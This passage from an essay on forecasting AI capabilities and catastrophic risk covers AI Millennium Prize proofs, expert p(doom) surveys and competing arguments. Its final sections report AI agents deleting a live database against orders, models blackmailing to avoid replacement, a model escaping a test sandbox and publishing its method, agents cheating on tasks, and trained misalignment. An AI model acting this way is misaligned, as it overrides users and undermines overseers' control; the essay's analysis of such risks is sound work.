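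About a year later, on 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof by one of its internal systems that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can break down. According to The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026), as many as 10,000 AI agents worked on the proof at once for about 88 hours. OpenAI had set them to work on all six remaining Millennium Prize problems, and its researcher Noam Brown said, "We didn't expect it to solve any".

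On 20 November, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of code long, and that two organisations behind the proof-checking software endorsed it the next day. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) calls the announcement "a moment of enormous historic significance".

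The panel's forecasts for the nearer dates look much like a prediction that the old pace would continue. One solution in 25 years is a rate of 0.04 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one more solution within *t* years is 1 − e^(−0.04*t*), which gives 9% by the end of 2027 and 19% by the end of 2030. The experts' forecasts were 10% and 20%. The match may be a coincidence, but many of the less optimistic panellists cited this slow record. Human mathematicians had set it without capable AI, so it provided little information about how quickly AI would solve the problems.

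Other panellists argued that the problems needed creative breakthroughs that current AI could not make. One domain expert wrote that AI could find new results with known techniques, but only results that would be "very easy for top working mathematicians". The two proofs show that AI could do more than that by late 2026.

Some low forecasts had a better reason. The panel's question depends on a report from the Clay Mathematics Institute, and the prize rules require two years to pass after publication. Because of this rule, Mayland gave only a 2% chance for 2027, but 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. The institute says its evaluation will remain "unhurried", so the panel's question for 2027 could still resolve as "no". Someone who expected AI to succeed may therefore have given a low number for 2027 as a good forecast of how long the prize process would take. The forecasts for 2030 are a better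 guide to what people thought of AI, although the rules probably lowered those too, since the one earlier prize came more than seven years after the solution.

Forecasters outside the panel were also cautious. Before the proofs, 17 people had answered *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) on the forecasting site Metaculus, and their median date was December 2035. The question was stricter, since it required the AI to work independently and a journal to publish the result. Alpöge guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis, so that proof might not count, but the forecasters gave only a 26.5% chance of any qualifying proof before 2030.

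### From capability to harm

None of these results measures harm. An AI could prove the Riemann hypothesis without injuring anyone, and greater ability can make a system safer. Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers partly because they are good at detecting what is around them. Someone could have predicted every test score correctly and still not know whether AI would injure more people in 2027 than in 2026.

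The 2025 survey came closer to measuring danger when it asked whether OpenAI would raise the risk ratings it gives its own models. The median respondent saw a 30% chance that the rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats would rise from medium to high, and it did. Epoch AI thinks respondents underestimated how much a model could help people without expert training. This is a more worrying mistake than misjudging a mathematics score, but the rating still covers only what a model could help someone do. How many people try, and how many succeed, also depends on the company's safeguards, the difficulty of obtaining materials and policing.

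A person's success at forecasting AI capabilities doesn't show whether their fears about AI are justified either. In the 2022 tournament, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had no clear relation to their estimates of long-term risk.

The forecasting record weakens the common reassurance that if AI can't yet do something dangerous, it probably won't be able to soon. A company that tests a model and finds it can't carry out a cyberattack has learned something useful about that model, but it should repeat the test on the next one because forecasters have often underestimated AI.

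## Expert judgments of catastrophic AI risk

Nobody can yet check forecasts of whether AI will cause a catastrophe this century. Researchers often call their estimate of the chance that it will "p(doom)". *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who puts it at 99%, with Yann LeCun, a pioneer of the neural networks behind today's AI, who thinks it is effectively zero. Much of the disagreement comes from whether people compare AI with earlier inventions, which makes human survival look almost certain, or with a cleverer species arriving among other animals, which makes it look doubtful.

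### The range of estimates

The 2022 forecasting tournament asked about disasters as well as test scores. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute wrote up the AI results, including the median answers. In 2023 the institute ran a follow-up, an adversarial collaboration between 11 people who were sceptical about extinction from AI and 11 who were concerned about it. For eight weeks they debated and tried to identify events before 2030 that would change their minds. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

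Two surveys reached more people. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see each other's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries between September and November 2025.

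| Who | Event caused by AI | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (2022) | More than 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | 2.13% |
| AI experts (2022) | The same | 12% |
| Superforecasters (2022) | Fewer than 5,000 people survive, by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts (2022) | The same | 3% |
| Sceptical group (2023) | Extinction or permanent collapse, by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Concerned group (2023) | The same | 20% |
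| AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment | 5% to 10% |
| Delphi experts (2025) | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses or comparable harm, by 2030, from AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% |

All of these are medians except the Delphi figure, which is a mean. An updated version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reports that in March 2026, Metaculus users put the chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 at 5%, with AI accounting for about three of the five percentage points.

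The wording of a question can change the answers greatly. The median AI researcher gave 5% when asked about extinction or disempowerment from "future AI advances", but 10% when the question specified that humans had failed to control AI. Losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction or disempowerment, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. Wording had a far larger effect among the public. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader pointed out that people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute replied that experts and superforecasters were probably less affected, which is plausible but wasn't tested in the tournament.

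The estimates also depend on who takes part. About 42% of the tournament's experts and 9% of its superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a possible cause of extinction. The choice of participants can also lower the estimates. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that the AI experts who knew least about safety research were the least concerned. Perhaps they would worry more if they knew the arguments, or perhaps people who are already worried are more likely to study them.

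The superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were nearly twice as likely as AI, the newer hazard, to cause a catastrophe by 2100 (4% compared with 2.13%), but that AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction (0.38% compared with 0.074%). Participants who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for nuclear war and pandemics, so general pessimism or optimism seems to explain some of the disagreement about AI.

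### What counted as a catastrophe in the Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues divided the dangers of AI into 24 kinds. The experts gave 18 of them at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 under "business as usual", meaning that governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. These numbers are much higher than the tournament's, mainly because Saeri and colleagues defined catastrophe much more broadly.

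More than a million deaths would count as a catastrophe, as would financial losses of more than $100 billion or comparable damage to something like democracy or privacy. Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005, so a wave of cyberattacks that did as much damage would qualify even if it killed no one. In the tournament, a catastrophe had to kill a tenth of humanity, or about 800 million people. The AI experts put the chance of an AI catastrophe on that scale by 2030 at 0.35%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.01%.

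The 18 estimates also can't be combined into an overall probability of catastrophe, because the risks overlap. An AI that helped to make a biological weapon, for example, could count both as a dangerous capability and as a weapon. If the risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, there would be an 85% chance of at least one catastrophe by 2030. The experts never gave such a figure, and because of the overlap, Saeri and colleagues warn against inferring one.

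When the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions, their estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%. Four other risks also stayed above 10%: weapons and cyberattacks, concentration of power, inequality and unemployment, and environmental damage. Most of these are old problems that AI could make worse, so the experts were not mainly worried about AI's strangest dangers.

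MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, argues that most risk-management frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable. That is clearly right if the catastrophe is a million deaths, but less clear if it is a loss of $100 billion, which is less than 0.1% of the world's yearly output. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the experts had no proven forecasting record, rated only the risks they specialised in, and may already have been more worried than other experts.

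### Whether good forecasters are more worried

The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the tournament's 38 resolved questions with their estimates of several long-term risks. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. Short-run accuracy therefore gives no reason to prefer the superforecasters' low estimates of extinction or the experts' higher ones, even though the experts forecast AI test scores better.

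This was a weak test, because the groups were about equally accurate and many of the questions had nothing to do with AI. The tournament also scored how well people predicted each other's forecasts. The best fifth of AI experts on this measure put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.24%, compared with 3% for AI experts as a whole, but that fifth was only five people. Superforecasters did better than experts on this measure only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, a small group who often discuss forecasts together.

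Debate also did little to resolve the disagreement. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion in the tournament hardly changed either side's views, although participants could earn money for persuading others. In the adversarial collaboration, the concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20% and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said this was because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI.

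By then, each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Both thought AI would probably outperform people at nearly all economically important mental work by 2100 (90% among sceptics, 88% among the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, that AI would cause a very bad outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a collapse in population or well-being. Much of their disagreement over this century is therefore about how fast the world can change.

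### "It has never happened"

Many of the sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary notes in their favour that no technology has ever wiped out humanity, none that could kill more than a million people has been cheap and easy to copy, and no supply chain has been able to run without people. Another reader adds that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why several old patterns will break, and each step in the explanation could be wrong.

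*The Economics of p(doom)* matches the superforecasters' 0.38% with an illustrative scenario called "Nothing Ever Changes". The label is unfair to the sceptics in the collaboration, who expected AI to bring about major changes but doubted that it would seek to kill everyone, that it could reach people in remote places, and that governments would let it try.

Most of this record doesn't count as exposure to AI more capable than people, because no such system existed. *Are very low p(doom) estimates epistemically justifiable?* quotes a comment that past patterns don't automatically continue, so one has to compare explanations for why they held. Humanity may have survived its inventions because they could not act without people, which would offer little reassurance about an invention that can, or because people notice dangers and respond, which would be more reassuring.

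*Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk* claims that many machine-learning researchers assume things will go well until overwhelming evidence shows otherwise. This is one writer's impression, but the attitude it describes is a mistake. A long record of safety can justify a low estimate of the risk, but it doesn't justify waiting for proof, because the danger might leave nobody time to respond.

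### "It is unprecedented"

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is a normal technology. Thompson accepts that its economic effects have looked normal so far, but argues that its dangers look abnormal because AI systems develop abilities their makers did not foresee. Thompson thinks this could justify extraordinary government action, such as stopping companies from releasing some products.

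The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whose newsletter *AI Snake Oil* Tokson criticised, draw nearly the opposite conclusion from the lack of precedent. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* adds that even past economic transformations and accidents that caused mass deaths can't show how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

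A technology without precedent has no safety record to reassure us but, as with an untried drug, that is not itself evidence of danger. Whether AI has precedents also depends on how one describes it. Nothing has ever outperformed humans at all mental work, but many products have had hazards that their makers discovered only after release. Thompson's point about unforeseen abilities is better evidence of risk than newness, because it identifies a way testing could fail. It is a strong reason to test models thoroughly and keep monitoring them after release, but it doesn't show that the unforeseen abilities will be catastrophic.

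### "It is a normal technology"

In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so its effects will spread over decades. Electric motors were on sale in the 1880s, but they didn't make American factories much more productive until the 1920s, after owners had redesigned buildings and ways of working. Companies that adopt AI also have to develop products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators.

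That is a good argument about jobs, but it can't be the whole case for safety. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their latest statement in *AI as Normal Technology* (May 2026) that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their case on misuse depends instead on whether a new ability helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society prepares. They prefer spreading defences across society to restricting AI itself. Limits on nuclear weapons could work because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain, but Kapoor and Narayanan think rivals could match the leading AI models within months. They are more open to testing models before release, since it could give defenders extra time.

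AI probably helps attackers more in some fields and defenders more in others. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but developing and distributing a vaccine takes months. *AI is not normal technology* considers biological attacks the most concrete catastrophic danger. It also argues that some of Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about how good AI would be at forecasting and persuasion have already proved wrong or soon will. Such failures weaken their claim that AI's abilities have low ceilings, but not their claim that organisations change slowly.

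AI companies can also start using a new model on the day they finish training it. The slow spread of AI through hospitals and law firms therefore gives little protection against a failure inside the company that built the model.

The normal-technology view is hard to test as a whole. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, its supporters call it a worldview and criticise people who moved towards it because OpenAI's GPT-5 had disappointed them. One product is indeed little evidence. But because the view predicts decades of gradual change, its supporters could also keep holding it through several years of surprises. Its separate predictions about adoption, attack and defence are therefore more useful than the label "normal".

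### "A cleverer species displaces the others"

The concerned group compared AI with the arrival of humans, who helped drive many large mammals to extinction on most continents. Humans wanted meat and land and were better at getting them, so they could do this without hating the animals. An AI much more capable than people might harm them in the same way if it pursued resources for some other goal.

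This comparison gives very different estimates depending on which animals one counts. Between about 50,000 and 10,000 years ago, roughly two thirds of the world's genera of large land mammals died out, although changes in climate probably contributed. By contrast, less than 2% of known mammal species have died out since 1500, when humans were far more powerful, and some species, such as rats and raccoons, have done well. One concerned participant lowered their estimate after learning more about how often other species had died out once humans arrived.

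Some forecasters in the tournament argued that an AI would have no more reason to hunt down isolated tribes than people have to exterminate raccoons. This is a good reply to the claim that AI would kill everyone, but a weak one to the claim that it would do enormous harm, because humans have killed very large numbers of animals without trying to make them extinct. The two groups in the collaboration also disagreed about the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of people before 2100, with medians of 1% and 32%.

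A better objection is that developers choose what AI systems learn and can retrain or delete them, whereas nobody designed humans to serve mammoths. Breeding dogs may therefore be a closer comparison than competition between wild species. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks responded to such objections in 2023 by arguing that competition between companies could itself act like natural selection. If deceptive or power-seeking systems earn more money, companies may copy them more. Companion apps that use guilt to keep people talking are a small example of this pressure, though laws and customers can push the other way. The argument therefore depends on whether developers can control their systems' goals, and the history of mammals provides little evidence about that.

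### Would human-like AI be safer?

Some specialists argue that an AI modelled on the human brain would be safer than an alien design, which is close to the naturalness heuristic. Patrick Mineault and colleagues (2024) point out in *NeuroAI for AI Safety* that humans are the only known agents with general intelligence. People usually cope with unfamiliar situations, explore safely, understand what others mean and cooperate. They suggest that engineers might make AI safer by copying how brains do these things.

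Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* considers the most literal version of brain-like AI, a detailed computer copy of a particular person's brain. Such a copy might keep the person's values. But research toward it could first produce an AI that used some of the brain's methods without human values, and Bostrom thought that might be more dangerous than an AI designed from scratch.

Humanity's safety record would not carry over even to a perfect copy of a human mind. People are limited because they live among others of similar ability, need their help, and die. A copy that thought a thousand times faster and could duplicate itself would have few of these limits, and people with unchecked power have often used it terribly.

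Some evidence suggests that copying the brain helps with narrower problems. Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues (2020) added a simulation of the brain's first visual processing area to image-recognition programs, which made the programs harder to fool with tiny changes to a picture. Ilia Sucholutsky and Thomas Griffiths (2023) compared 491 vision models and found that those whose judgments of similarity were closest to people's were more robust. But some of the least human-like models also learned well from a few examples, so likeness to people helped but was not necessary. Neither study tested whether a system had safe goals.

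Language models learn from human writing and seem to pick up human vices from it. Jan Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model to write insecure computer code without warning the user. The model then gave malicious answers on unrelated subjects and sometimes said that AI should enslave humans. This didn't happen when users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class. The model seems to have learned a very human pattern, something like a bad character.

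Human-like systems may still be easier to supervise. Many current models work through problems in ordinary language before answering, so people can check the text for signs of bad intentions. Tomek Korbak and colleagues, from several AI companies and research groups, warned in 2025 that further training could make this text less revealing. A very unhuman system can also be safe. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, works nothing like a human mind and shows no sign of wanting anything. It is more useful to know what a system is trying to do, what it can access and whether people can stop it than how closely it resembles a brain.

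### What recent incidents change

AI systems have now acted against people's wishes in ways that matter. In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a customer's live database after being told to change nothing. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations, with Claude doing 80% to 90% of the work. A few of the attacks succeeded.

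Tests have revealed further problems. In June 2025, Anthropic put 16 models from several companies in fictional offices where they learned that someone planned to replace them. Many, including Claude, used blackmail in at least some trials. In April 2026, Anthropic reported that an early version of its Mythos model had escaped from a restricted computer during a test. Researchers had told it to try to escape, but it then published details of its method online without being asked. Kapoor and Narayanan note that Google's agents appeared to cheat in an early attempt at building an operating system, so Google added safeguards and ran the task again.

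The hacking campaign shows that AI can do much of the work of a real attack, but people chose the targets. The blackmail supports a prediction theorists made years earlier, that systems pursuing almost any goal would have a reason to avoid being shut down. It is weaker evidence about how models behave in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately left them few other ways to protect their goals. None of the cases shows that an AI could defeat a determined response by governments, which many sceptics consider the hardest step towards extinction.

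The participants in the adversarial collaboration said in advance what would change their minds. The most useful test they found was whether evaluators would conclude by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off outside the laboratory. If so, the median sceptic's estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe would rise from 0.1% to about 1%. If not, the median concerned participant's estimate would fall from 25% to about 23%. Either result would leave most of the disagreement in place. None of the incidents described here meets all three of the test's conditions.

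Nor can anyone calculate the chance of a catastrophe by counting small incidents. Suppose that 1,000 AI incidents a year each do at least $1 million of damage. The number that do at least $1 billion depends on how quickly incidents become rarer as they get larger:

| How the number of incidents falls with size | Incidents of at least $1 billion |
|---|---|
| With the square root of the damage | About 32 a year |
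| In proportion to the damage | 1 a year |
| With the square of the damage | 1 in 1,000 years |

Only the largest incidents can show which row is right, and there are very few of them. A catastrophe might also happen in a way that has no smaller version.

An incident can make later ones less likely because developers fix what went wrong. After its agent deleted a customer's database, Replit began separating customers' test data from their live data. A year without reported incidents could mean that such fixes had worked, or that more capable systems had become better at hiding what they do. Investigators therefore need to look for concealed misbehaviour as well as count known cases.
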